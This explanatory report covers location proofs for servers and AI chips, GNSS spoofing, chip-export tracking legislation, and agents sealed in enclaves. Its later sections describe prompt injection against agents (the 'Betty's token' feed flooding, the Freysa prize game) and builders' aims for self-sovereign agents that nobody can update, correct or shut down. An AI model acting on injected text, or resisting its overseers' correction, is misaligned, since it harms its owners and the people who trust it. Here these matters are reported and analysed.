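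Researchers have since studied how much entanglement the cheats need. The general attack first needed a doubly exponential amount. A later version needs a number of entangled pairs that is exponential in the size of the protocol's messages, according to *Quantum Cryptography Beyond Quantum Key Distribution* (2015). The proven minimum is much smaller and grows only in proportion to the number of ordinary bits that the verifiers send. The amount an attack actually requires may be anywhere between the two.

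### Experiments with light

*Towards experimental demonstration of quantum position verification using true single photons* (2025) reported only first steps towards a working system. *Relativistic Position Verification with Coherent States* (Fan-Yuan, Shan and colleagues, 2026) described a complete one, in which two verifiers about 2 kilometres apart located a device between them to within 75 metres. In each round, the verifiers sent a faint laser pulse and 40 ordinary bits. The device used the bits to look up its measurement setting in a table that the two sides had agreed on beforehand.

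The table had an entry for each of the 2⁴⁰ possible combinations and filled a terabit of memory. Looking up an entry took 117 nanoseconds, the largest single delay in the system and equivalent to about 35 of the 75 metres. The team reduced the other delays with hollow-core fibre and fast optical switches. Laser pulses sometimes contain more than one photon, so a helper could keep one and forward another. The team therefore assumed that cheaters win every such round, and set the passing score high enough to allow for it.

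The honest device handles one pulse at a time, while the cheats need more entanglement as the number of ordinary bits grows. Fan-Yuan and colleagues' formula gives only about five entangled pairs per round for 40 bits, but at 2 million rounds a second the cheats would need about 10 million pairs a second. Each additional bit doubles the size of the table, so the verifiers cannot easily raise this requirement much further with the same design.

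Kavuri and colleagues removed a different assumption, that the quantum equipment works as its maker says. One verifier and the device share entangled particles and measure them in a Bell test, in which such particles give more closely linked results than any answers arranged in advance could. The results show that a quantum measurement took place, even if an opponent built the particle source and detectors. The verifiers still have to trust their ordinary clocks and recording equipment.

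The verifiers were 195 metres apart, and the team ran the check 335 times over two days, for two or four minutes each time. They designed it so that cheats in the permitted class would pass with probability at most 2⁻⁶⁴. The check confined the device to a region 4.53 times smaller in volume than any classical check with the same delays could guarantee against colluding helpers.

That class of cheats is narrow, because even the stronger version of the test assumes their prior entanglement has an average strength of at most 0.000008, on a scale where one perfectly entangled pair counts as 1. Kavuri and colleagues proved that longer challenges would protect against much better-equipped cheats, but their experiment used only the simplest kind of challenge.

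Both systems need dedicated optical equipment and cover only a campus-sized area. Kavuri and colleagues expect quantum networks to extend the range, because the entangled particles can travel slowly as long as the ordinary messages are fast. For now, an owner who wants to know which country a server is in has to use a key and landmarks.

### Satellite positioning

The Global Positioning System (GPS) and Europe's Galileo solve a different problem. They tell a device where it is, but they don't prove it to anyone else. Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time. The receiver compares the arrival times and solves an equation for each satellite:

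measured distance = true distance + c × clock error

Here c is the speed of light. The receiver has four unknowns, its three coordinates and its clock error, so it needs at least four satellites.

A satellite positioning receiver never replies to the satellites, so there is no round-trip time to limit cheating. Extra delay in a landmark check can only make a device look further away, but changing the arrival times of satellite signals can move the calculated position in any direction.

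Civilian satellite navigation signals have a public format, so anyone with suitable equipment can imitate, or "spoof", them. One theory was that Iran used spoofing to capture the RQ-170 drone. Spoofing is now routine. The European Commission (2025) reported that a growing number of users, including civil aircraft, experience position errors of hundreds of kilometres every day, particularly around the Baltic, the Black Sea and parts of the Middle East. RNTF's *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026) presents Georgia Tech research that identified the 22 hot spots by studying ships.

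### Signed satellite signals

In July 2025, Galileo introduced a defence called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), which lets a receiver check that the navigation data, such as the satellites' positions, came from Galileo. *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works.

OSNMA has only 20 bits a second in the signal, which is very little for digital signatures. Galileo instead computes short tags with a secret key and publishes the key afterwards. The satellite typically sends the data in one 30-second block, the tag in the next and the key in the one after that. The receiver stores the data and the tag until the key arrives. A forger would have to produce the right tag before Galileo publishes the key.

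The receiver also has to check that the key is genuine. Galileo creates a long chain of keys, each the hash of the next one to be published, and signs only the first with an ordinary digital signature. Suppose, as a simplified example, that the hash squares a number and keeps the last two digits. Starting from 37, Galileo gets 69, then 61, then 21. It signs 21, then publishes 61, 69 and 37 in that order. When 61 arrives, the receiver squares it and gets 3,721, which ends in the signed 21. When 69 arrives, its square ends in 61. With a real hash function, nobody can work out the next key from those already published.

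After Galileo publishes a key, anyone can use it to make valid tags, so the receiver must reject tags that arrive too late. It compares the time in the signal with its own clock and typically allows a difference of 30 seconds. Wang and colleagues showed that this reliance on the clock is a weakness. When they could also influence the clock, two commercial and two open-source receivers accepted false positions and times as authentic. The attack didn't need to break the cryptography, because the check only compares the two times and doesn't show that either is correct. Wilhelm's shopping agent similarly depended on a trustworthy clock to stop a merchant from reviving an expired copy.

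OSNMA helps receivers to recognise false data but doesn't prevent spoofing or jamming, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026). It covers only the data in the signal, not the signal's arrival time, from which the receiver calculates distance. Another service under development will partly fill this gap by encrypting the pattern that receivers use to time one of Galileo's signals. Users will download the encrypted patterns in advance and unlock them with OSNMA keys that Galileo publishes later, so the receiver won't have to store a permanent secret. According to *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway*, the first internal tests took place in December 2025, and the centre plans to encrypt the signal on nearly all the satellites during 2026.

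Signed signals protect an honest user from an outsider better than they protect a remote owner from a dishonest host. A host controls the cable between the antenna and the receiver, so it could put the antenna in one country and the receiver in another. The signals would all be genuine and equally late, so the receiver would treat the delay as an error in its own clock and calculate the antenna's position. Sealing the receiver doesn't prevent this unless the antenna is inside the seal, or a trusted and very accurate clock reveals the delay.

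Trucks provide a large practical test of whether satellite positioning can resist cheating by its own users. A tachograph records how long a driver has been on the road, and a driver or haulage company may want to falsify the record. Since December 2025, every newly registered truck and bus in the EU has had to carry a smart tachograph that supports OSNMA. The PATROL project demonstrated how to build OSNMA into these devices and combined it with other defences against spoofing.

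### What the proof locates

Hancke and Kuhn state that distance bounding proves that whoever holds a certain secret is within a given radius. The landmark check proves the same about whoever holds a device's private key. Neither shows where the rest of the computer is. O'Gara and colleagues warn that if the owner of a chip can read its key and load it onto another chip, the second chip can answer the landmarks from a permitted place while the first works elsewhere. Every reply would be correct and on time. The same applies to any key that an attacker can derive from an extracted root key, as with AMD's Milan processors.

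Even if the key stays in its chip, the owner must also know that the agent is in the same place. A small security chip in Amsterdam could answer every challenge while the agent ran on a server on another continent. The key used to answer the landmarks must therefore belong to the same hardware that attests to the agent's code.

The quantum checks need no key, so a thief has nothing to copy. But without a key, they show only that someone with suitable equipment is at the claimed position. To confirm that a particular agent is there, its owner needs a key that identifies it, and must again rely on nobody having copied that key.

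## How are location proofs used for AI chips and cloud machines?

The US government now wants proof that AI chips it approved for export are still in the countries they were shipped to. A chip's owner may be the smuggler, so export officials want evidence that the owner can't fake. Cloud customers want proof that an enclave is in a guarded building, where nobody can attach an interposer to its memory. They usually accept the word of the company that runs the building, but have to check that it applies to the particular machine they are using.

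### Missing chips

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, mentions an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 of them into China in 2024 and 2025. Such estimates are very uncertain because nobody can count the chips that investigators have missed. In May 2025, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting its chips. On 3 December 2026, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026), he told a Senate committee that he believed smuggling was happening.

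A chip may pass through a server builder, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and it could be diverted at each sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces the export rules, can send inspectors, but they can be deceived. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe the 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server builder Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men showed inspectors dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers in place of equipment that had already gone to China. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking serial numbers first, then confirming a chip's identity by having it attest to that identity while powered on. A dummy would fail the second check because it can't answer a cryptographic challenge.

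### Timing signed replies from a chip

In their 2024 report *Location Verification for AI Chips*, written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Brass and Aarne proposed checking chips' locations remotely. The report compares several methods and favours having landmarks time the chips' signed replies. Satellite positioning would be a poor substitute because its signals often can't get through a data centre's walls and can be spoofed, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out.

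Advanced AI chips already contain a unique private key for attestation, so much of what the method needs exists. Avellar and Grunewald describe the remaining steps. The chipmaker issues a firmware update that lets the chip answer landmarks and keeps its key in protected storage. The chipmaker also sets up landmarks in or near the main data-centre hubs. BIS then periodically asks exporters or owners to start a check with the nearest landmark. Brass and Aarne estimated that the firmware would cost less than $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is little for a company like NVIDIA.

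The check only has to distinguish one country from another, and how hard that is depends on how far apart they are. Suppose a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, buys some chips, and a landmark in Singapore times their replies. The Chinese island of Hainan is roughly 2,000 kilometres from the landmark. If a chip replies within 12 milliseconds, it is at most 1,800 kilometres away, even if the signal travels at the speed of light, so it is not on Hainan. A chip that is actually in Johor has plenty of time to sign its reply and send it through an ordinary network.

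A chip in Hanoi is much harder to distinguish from one in China, because the border is only about 140 kilometres away and light covers that distance and back in less than a millisecond. Each millisecond that the verifier allows for signing or network delays adds 150 kilometres to the limit, so even a small allowance could leave room for the chip to be in China.

A prototype of the method, which Avellar and Grunewald call rudimentary, already works on NVIDIA's H100. It is good evidence that chips already on the market can respond to a landmark after a software change, but little evidence of how a worldwide network of landmarks would perform against well-funded smugglers.

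NVIDIA has since built its own version. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres, and confirmed to Reuters that it could indicate which country a chip was in. The location feature, which was due to appear first on Blackwell chips, uses the delay between the chip and servers run by NVIDIA. Customers could choose whether to install the software, but *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in November 2026 NVIDIA began to demand that "neoclouds" outside the United States, which specialise in renting out AI chips, use it to prove where their chips are. Because NVIDIA runs both the software and the servers that do the timing, a government relying on the results would have to trust the company that sold the chips.

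### Fooling the check

Avellar and Grunewald warn that owners could slow down or speed up replies, and that an intruder could take over a landmark. Changing the delay can mislead methods based on typical internet speeds, but not a check based strictly on the speed of light. The remedies they list are a dense network of landmarks around high-risk countries and a central register of where each chip is supposed to be.

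The register also matters because a smuggled chip doesn't have to answer. Its new owner can keep it off the internet so that no landmark can find it. But the landmarks can detect that a chip registered in Johor has stopped replying from near Singapore, and the registered buyer then has to explain why. Some explanations will be innocent, such as a broken cable or a failed chip, so somebody has to follow them up. The check also can't cover the journey to the data centre, because a chip in a crate or a warehouse has no power. If a thief diverts it there, the check can't reveal the theft until the chip's first reply is due.

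### Timing compared with inspections

*Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared the options on whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise explained in his interview with Tavenner that only timing checks and physical inspections met all four criteria.

Avellar and Grunewald looked at many of the same methods and asked which could be working within about a year.

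| Method | Avellar and Grunewald: effectiveness | Avellar and Grunewald: intrusion on the owner | Meets all four CSET criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Yes |
| Inspection by video | Medium | Relatively invasive | No |
| Sending selected chips back for inspection | High | Relatively invasive | No |
| Timing replies to landmarks | High | Not invasive | Yes |

Avellar and Grunewald rate sending chips back highly, but the CSET researchers judged every method except inspections and timing to be too insecure. In the version Avellar and Grunewald describe, BIS names a few serial numbers at random, and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a US embassy or a similar office. A chip that is secretly in another country would be hard to deliver on time. The disruption would be small, since technicians already replace faulty chips, at a rate of about 0.45%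 a year in one group of 1,056. However, Avellar and Grunewald's high rating depends on training embassy staff to spot replicas and chips with swapped serial numbers.

The CSET team simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate how many diverted chips each method would catch. Physical inspections never found more chips per dollar than timing did. That is a strong result for timing, but it comes from a model, and there is little experience with real smugglers to test it against. Feldgoise and his colleagues think that timing has serious limitations and that inspectors should follow up its leads. They expect timing to deter some smuggling by making it more expensive, but say nobody can know how much.

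Avellar and Grunewald recommend a similar combination, with timing as a continuous first check, video for anything suspicious and inspectors for the worst cases. They think a method can be worth having even if it can be evaded. That is reasonable for export controls, which aim to make smuggling slower and more expensive, but not for an owner whose agent holds a wallet key, who could lose all the money to one successful evasion.

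### Recognising a chip without a key

Timing checks fail if someone copies the chip's key to a decoy. Tee and Happel (2026) point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that NVIDIA did not design its confidential mode to withstand advanced physical attacks. They propose recognising the chip by small manufacturing differences, much as a PUF does.

The method makes a GPU's processing units race to read a shared counter and add one to it. The number each unit reads gives its place in the order. This order varies from chip to chip, so the numbers form a fingerprint. The verifier also sends a seed, a number that determines which threads take part in each round and how long they wait before joining. A new seed gives a new fingerprint, so a cheater can't simply replay an old answer.

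The verifier records each chip's fingerprints for many seeds before the chip is sold, and later looks for the closest match. Suppose for one seed chip A gave 12, 7 and 30, and chip B gave 9, 15 and 26. A chip now answers the same seed with 11, 8 and 30. The differences add up to 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 for chip A and 2 + 7 + 4 = 13 for chip B, so the verifier concludes it is chip A.

Tee and Happel tested 24 H200 chips rented from a cloud provider, with two seeds and ten runs for each pairing of chip and seed. They used eight runs as the reference record and checked the other two against it. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time. Using the better match of two runs, they identified it every time, although with so few chips the true rate could be as low as 98.5%.

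This is a promising start, but 24 chips is a small sample. A working system would have to distinguish a chip from any other a smuggler might own. Tee and Happel don't yet know whether a fingerprint survives temperature changes, transport or years of use. Since the verifier has to record the fingerprints before sale, the method doesn't help with chips already abroad unless their owners bring them in to be fingerprinted.

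Timing is the most awkward problem, because one run takes about 2.9 seconds. A cheat who ran the function just 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal to travel 4,350 kilometres and back. That is more than twice the distance between Singapore and Hainan. Tee and Happel acknowledge that an opponent might speed the function up or simulate the chip, and they expect that finding out whether this is possible would take several rounds of attack and repair. Their experiment tested whether the method could identify a chip, but did not test location.

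### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require some form of location checking. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the main provisions of the committee's version.

Within a year of the Act becoming law, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism must make it possible to reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, as far as is practicable and with techniques feasible at the time. It can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and examples include periodic audits at the buyer's site. The Act therefore doesn't require timing checks, although Commerce could choose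 them.

Commerce would also have a year to write a rule requiring companies to tell BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after a reasonable time to check or repair it. This covers chips that stop responding as well as chips that respond from the wrong place. Commerce would assess stronger mechanisms within two years and, if it wished, could require them up to two years after that. If the Act became law in December 2026, basic protection would be due by the end of 2027, and stronger protection might not be compulsory until about the end of 2030.

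Rehman objects to these deadlines. The 2025 bill gave Commerce 180 days for the basic requirement and a year for the assessment. She also objects to the word "periodic", because a company that knows when the auditors are coming can prepare for them, as the alleged Super Micro scheme illustrates. The wording allows Commerce to make unannounced inspections but doesn't require it to.

The Act's sponsors then attached it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Negotiators released the text of the bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, on 8 December 2026. It includes the Chip Security Act and two other bills on exports to China, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish report that draws on the South China Morning Post and Bloomberg. The House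 Rules Committee was to consider the bill on 9 December, before the final votes in both chambers, so the Act was not yet law. Its deadlines could still differ from those in the earlier committee version.

### Is the technology ready?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Trade associations also want the technology validated on a global scale before the law takes effect. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, calls this a catch-22, because nobody can validate a system at that scale without deploying it.

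Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and one of the bill's sponsors, says NVIDIA has privately taken a different view from the association. He told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that when he raised the technical requirements with the company's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) also quotes him as saying "They never put anything in writing", and reports that NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine. This is one side's account of a private conversation, but it fits with NVIDIA's later requirement that some of its own customers prove where their chips are.

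Supporters also point to Google, which already tracks the chips in its data centres for security purposes, according to two people with direct knowledge who spoke to Reuters (*US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*). That shows that tracking a large fleet is manageable, but Google owns both the chips and the buildings and has no reason to deceive itself. The check has not been tested against an owner who is trying to defeat it.

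The industry's objection is stronger against compulsory timing checks than against the committee's version of the Act, which requires only what is feasible. A company that doubts timing checks could argue for inspections instead. The R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) makes a separate objection, that moving the Act through the defence bill has cut short the debate about it.

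Reliable location checks might benefit some chip companies. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that without such checks, a US government worried about smuggling through a third country might restrict exports to that country altogether. Evidence of where the chips are could let companies keep selling there. A government would need to be highly confident in that evidence to relax its rules, and the gaps in the timing check make that unlikely soon.

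### Tying an enclave to a data centre

Verifying location is easier for a cloud customer in one respect, because an honest company can usually vouch for the building. The customer still has to link the company's statement to the right machine. An Intel TDX report doesn't show where the processor is. A TPM in the server can identify the machine, provided the cloud company has issued a certificate for the TPM's key.

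A customer who asks for both documents can still be fooled, because they may come from different machines. An attacker could run the customer's program on a server at home and rent another server from a reputable cloud company. The home server would provide a genuine Intel report and the rented one a genuine TPM statement, and together they would look like evidence of one machine in a guarded data centre.

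Rezabek and colleagues designed Proof of Cloud to prevent this. The virtual machine has a virtual TPM, a software version of the TPM chip backed by the cloud company's hardware. The Intel report authenticates the virtual TPM's signing key, and the cloud company's certificate covers that TPM. The Intel report and the virtual TPM both record the firmware, the core of the operating system and its settings as the virtual machine starts. A verifier compares the two records and rejects the evidence if they differ.

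The records don't match automatically because Intel's processor and the TPM group the measurements differently. A small program inside the virtual machine reads the TPM's log and recalculates the values so the verifier can compare them. The scheme is stricter for a customer who rents a whole physical server. An Intel feature measures that server's hypervisor as it starts, and the virtual TPM's signing key is sealed to those measurements, so the proof fails if someone changes the hypervisor.

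Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype on Google Cloud servers with TDX and proved the design secure against a host running malicious software. The design does not yet work on AMD's SEV-SNP, because SEV-SNP measures only a virtual machine's initial state. Arm's design would be suitable, but Rezabek and colleagues knew of no ordinary server that includes it.

The proof depends on the cloud company protecting its buildings and certifying only TPMs that are inside them. Rezabek and colleagues argue that it will, because the damage to its reputation from attacking its own customers would far outweigh any gain. Wilhelm and colleagues gave much the same reason in 1998 for trusting the maker of a sealed computer. This reasoning is less convincing for a small, little-known company than for a large one, and less convincing when a government orders the company to cooperate. If the link to the TPM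 fails, the customer still has the ordinary protection of the enclave, but no longer knows who holds the machine.

### An organisation's signature on the chip

Sakurai's TEE Anchor does not use a TPM. Each current server processor with enclaves has a unique identifier, which appears in its attestation report or in the manufacturer's certificate. An organisation that owns a server first checks that this evidence is genuine, then signs a certificate containing the identifier. Anyone who later deals with the server performs the usual attestation and checks that the identifier matches the one in the organisation's certificate.

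Suppose a bank has signed a certificate for processor 2046, and an attacker has processor 7713 at home. The attacker can copy the bank's certificate, which is public, but the home machine's report contains 7713, so the check fails. It fails even if the attacker has extracted the home machine's attestation key and can forge reports, because the maker's certificate ties that key to processor 7713. This is useful after TEE.fail, which made forging reports cheap. Sakurai had the organisation sign the identifier rather than the attestation key because the key changes with every security update, which would require a new certificate each time.

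The extra check added about 5 milliseconds to an attestation on Intel processors, while a statement from a physical TPM takes about 550 milliseconds and one from a virtual TPM about 300. Sakurai counts the shorter time as an advantage over Proof of Cloud, but half a second matters little to an agent that attests only once, at startup. The stronger argument is that a TPM is another component that can fail, as TPM-FAIL showed.

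Several companies and groups offer something similar:

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | What links the machine to them | Processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's signing key for cloud companies | A cloud company registered with AMD | A signing key that AMD issues for that company | AMD |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | The owner's signature on an Intel identifier | Intel |
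| Proof of Cloud | The cloud company | The company's certificate for a TPM | Intel TDX so far |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | The organisation's signature on the processor's identifier | Intel, AMD and Arm (Arm tested only in emulation) |

The Proof of Cloud Alliance, despite its name, is a separate project. Its members keep a public register that links processor identifiers to physical locations, and they add a machine only after a majority vote. The evidence may include a member's visit to the site or tamper-evident radio tags. This suits networks whose participants don't trust one another and have no single organisation they all trust. Sakurai's scheme takes less work because each organisation decides alone, but the verifier then has to decide which organisations to trust, since a certificate from an unknown company proves only that the company signed it.

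A TEE Anchor certificate also contains no address. It shows who manages the machine, and a bank with data centres in four countries would sign the same kind of certificate in all of them. If a server is sold or stolen, its certificate remains valid until the bank revokes it. The bank can do this without waiting for the processor's maker, but it has to notice that the server is missing, and verifiers have to keep checking the list of revoked certificates. Landmarks could reveal some of these moves, because a server moved to another country would no longer reply quickly enough.

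### What a chip's location tells an owner about a program

A timing check on an AI chip doesn't show what software the chip is running. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in a server in Singapore, which might be working for an American company's local customers or for an intermediary with ties to China. Someone in China could also rent the chip over the internet without moving it from its permitted location. Avellar and Grunewald treat a chip's location, user and use as separate things to verify. For the user and use, they propose other measures, such as checking a buyer's ownership and auditing how much computing power cloud companies provide to each customer.

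Attestation links a location proof to a particular program. If a verifier knows that an enclave runs a certain agent, that the agent holds a certain private key, and that the enclave is in a certain building, then it knows where one copy of the agent with that key is running, but not whether it is the only copy. Anyone with the agent's unencrypted code and model weights can start another copy anywhere, and landmarks will not detect it because that copy never has to respond to them.

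The second copy won't have the key if the agent generated the key inside its enclave and never released it. Without the key, the copy can't sign payments or pass as the original, which may be all the protection the owner of an agent with a wallet needs. But a key service such as dstack's can give the same key to every approved machine, so there may be several complete copies. Finding one in Amsterdam is then no evidence that it's the only one. Only the key service's records could show how many machines have received the key. If the worry is what the program can do, the key gives no protection, since a stolen language model answers questions just as well without it.

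## Who can still change an AI agent that runs inside an enclave?

An owner can use attestation and location proofs to check which program is running and roughly where, but not who could later replace the program, cut off its model or take back its accounts. Some developers want nobody to have these powers, so that people who deal with an AI agent don't have to trust whoever built it. Critics answer that preventing all tampering would also prevent anyone from correcting the agent.

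### The pet rock experiment

In 2024 Nous Research, an AI company, joined members of Teleport and the Ethereum research group Flashbots in an experiment called "Setting your pet rock free". They set up a language-model agent named TEE_HEE, which had its own Ethereum wallet and posted every 30 minutes from its own X account.

The experimenters wanted to solve what they called the mechanical turk problem, named after the 18th-century chess machine with a player hidden inside. Their example was Truth Terminal, a chatbot by the artist Andy Ayrey. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) describes it as running its own Twitter account and obtaining $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen. Its fans launched a joke cryptocurrency that was briefly worth $1 billion. According to Nous Research, however, people copied the chatbot's words and posted them by hand. Outsiders had no way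 to check whether they did so faithfully. A promise to forget the password wouldn't have helped, because people can't forget on purpose.

For TEE_HEE, the experimenters gave an enclave the login details of an email account and a Twitter account. Software inside the enclave replaced both passwords with ones it generated, and removed other ways into the Twitter account, such as a linked phone number and open sessions. The wallet was simpler to secure because the enclave could generate the private key and never release it.

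Right after the password change, the hardware produced an attestation containing the account's name. The published code would include the name only after taking over the account. A follower could read the code, check that it matched the measurement, and conclude that the creators no longer had the password. That conclusion depended on Intel's TDX and the dstack framework, whose protection researchers defeated in 2025 with forged reports.

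The creators did not give up all control:

| Control | What its holder can do | Who held it in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Code updates | Replace the agent | Nobody for the first seven days |
| Passwords | Post as the agent | Only the enclave for the first seven days |
| Account recovery | Take the account back | The creators, after seven days |
| The accounts themselves | Suspend or close them | Twitter and the email provider |
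| The model | Change what the agent writes, or cut it off | OpenRouter and whoever ran the model behind it |
| The machine | Switch the agent off | The creators |

After seven days, the program revealed the login details to its administrators, who could then recover the account or pass it to a new agent. Nous Research compares an agent with a human minder to a tightrope walker attached to safety ropes, and says spectators want the real thing. The creators still kept a way to recover the account, but anyone who read the code could see it, which is an improvement on a private promise.

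### Updates, keys, models and bills

The update authority, whoever can change the code that a sealed system will accept, matters as much as the seal. One developer told Hu and colleagues that his company lets customers choose who approves updates: one person who holds the key, several people who must sign together, or the members of a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), who vote through a blockchain.

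If an agent gets its secrets from a key service such as dstack's, whoever approves new code can also approve a version that hands over the wallet. Anyone deciding whether to trust the agent therefore has to read the update rule as carefully as the code. If nobody can approve an update, this attack is impossible, but the agent's bugs can't be fixed.

The model is often outside the enclave. Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) observe in *VET Your Agent* that many agents run only light connecting code on their own host and call an outside company's model over the internet. The enclave's measurement covers the code that calls the model but not the model itself. The company can change the model or close the agent's account. TEE_HEE's creators said they were trusting OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, to handle theirs faithfully. A game developer told Hu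 and colleagues that most current agents collapse when someone cuts off their access to data or models.

An agent can avoid this dependence by running an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) in its own enclave. Ritual's *TEEs as the Execution Layer of Autonomous Intelligence* argues for this because an agent should keep its thinking, "not merely rent" it. Ritual is building a network for such agents, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Running the model this way removes one outside party but requires more expensive hardware, which somebody has to pay for.

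Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, define a self-sovereign agent as one that can acquire the resources it needs and keep operating without ongoing human participation. Its expected income has to cover its costs:

income ≥ model use + tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts

Suppose these costs come to 20 + 3 + 4 + 1 + 7 = 35 dollars a day. If the agent earns $30 a day, a sponsor has to pay the other $5 and can end the agent by stopping payment. If it earns $40, it doesn't need a sponsor, but the companies that sell it computing can still end it by stopping service.

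In April 2026, Qu and colleagues saw little evidence that agents could support themselves for long. They cited a 2025 test in which a leading agent succeeded on 2.5% of freelance projects, but models have improved quickly since then. Later in 2026, an essay in Hyperdimensional, an AI policy newsletter, argued that the strongest systems may already have the necessary abilities, and that the cost of computing is the only limit on self-copying that is built into AI itself.

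### Steering an agent without touching its code

A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as the same kind of text, so anyone who can get text in front of an agent can try to change what it does. This is called prompt injection. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of 317 works, includes it among the threats to agents that make payments.

Spore.fun is an experiment in which agents run in enclaves, issue their own cryptocurrencies and create new agents. A developer told Hu and colleagues that attackers flooded one agent's Twitter feed with mentions of "Betty's token" until the agent recorded as fact that it owned the token. The attackers did this without breaking the enclave or changing the agent's code. Sealing an agent's memory more tightly makes such false records harder for anyone to delete.

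Another agent, Freysa, was built as a game around this weakness. It controlled a prize fund, and players tried to talk it into paying out. Hu and Rong (2026) point out in *Sovereign Agents* that people could override its decisions only by persuading it. Its creators had closed the private ways of changing its decisions, but any stranger could still try to persuade it.

The host can also influence a sealed agent by holding back some of its messages. For example, an agent that trades on prices from several sources may decide differently if one source is always late.

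### Requiring several enclaves to agree

An agent depends less on any single machine if it runs in several enclaves that must approve each payment together. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (Acharya, 2025) describes how Shade agents do this on the NEAR blockchain. If an attacker takes over one enclave, the others still run the correct code and do not sign the attacker's payments.

Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of breaking into each of three enclaves, independently. The chance of breaking into all three is one in 8,000. But if each enclave is also offline 5% of the time, requiring all three to sign will block legitimate payments about 14% of the time. Requiring any two to sign cuts this to 0.7%, but also raises the attacker's chance to 0.7%.

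The chances are rarely independent in practice. If all three enclaves use the same maker's processors, one attack may work on all of them, and one company may own all three machines. Running several enclaves also gives little protection against bad inputs. If three copies of an agent read the same poisoned feed, all three may be misled about Betty's token and sign. Using different models or sources of information would help, but honest copies would then disagree more often.

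### VET and evidence that doesn't depend on the host

Grigor and colleagues assume that the host is malicious. It may swap the model, change what the agent reads, invent outputs or publish only the ones it likes. They mention developers who impersonated their own agents for financial gain. Their system, VET (Verifiable Execution Traces), lets outsiders recognise an output that didn't come from the declared agent, but it does not try to stop the host from cheating.

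Each agent has an identity document that lists its model and tools and how to verify each of them. The agent's identifier is a hash of this document, so it changes if the developer switches to a different model or tool. For each step, the host must supply a proof that the named model or tool produced that answer. A verifier checks every proof and whether the steps fit together. Someone who can't forge any of the individual proofs can't forge the whole chain either.

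For calls to an outside model, VET uses Web Proofs. A third party, the notary, takes part in the encrypted connection between the host and the model company, and neither the host nor the notary can complete the connection alone. The notary signs a commitment to the conversation without being able to read it. The host can then reveal the relevant parts while keeping its password for the service hidden. For public information such as market prices, VET can use a method with less overhead, in which an enclave fetches the data and attests to it.

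Notarising a request adds more delay as the conversation gets longer. With Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, an ordinary request took 1.80 seconds on average, while a notarised one took 2.46 seconds for the first message and 6.61 seconds for the 32nd. Passing the request through an enclave added only about 1 to 20% across the models tested. Grigor and colleagues also built a trading agent, VeriTrade, whose notarised decisions took 5.8 seconds on average, which is fast enough for an agent that trades occasionally.

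VET matters more now that attackers can forge attestations cheaply, because a notary's signature doesn't have to depend on a processor maker's secret. However, VET still requires trusting the notary to be honest and protect its signing key, and the model company to run the model it advertises.

The host also keeps some influence. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so a host that wants the agent to buy a certain coin could ask ten times, discard nine refusals and submit the one "buy" with a genuine proof. It could also delay a decision or resubmit an old one. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge this. They claim to have authenticated the agent's outputs, and describe preventing the host from significantly influencing its decisions as a goal for later work.

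### Why builders want agents that nobody can override

Hu and colleagues interviewed 13 people with experience deploying such agents, for 60 to 90 minutes each, and analysed ten recorded talks and panels, most of them from an Ethereum summit in 2025. The builders disagreed about what makes an agent decentralised. Their main motive was distrust of people. In cryptocurrency markets, for instance, promoters often sell their holdings suddenly and leave other investors with the loss. One developer said investors trust an agent because no human holds its keys, so nobody will dump the coins.

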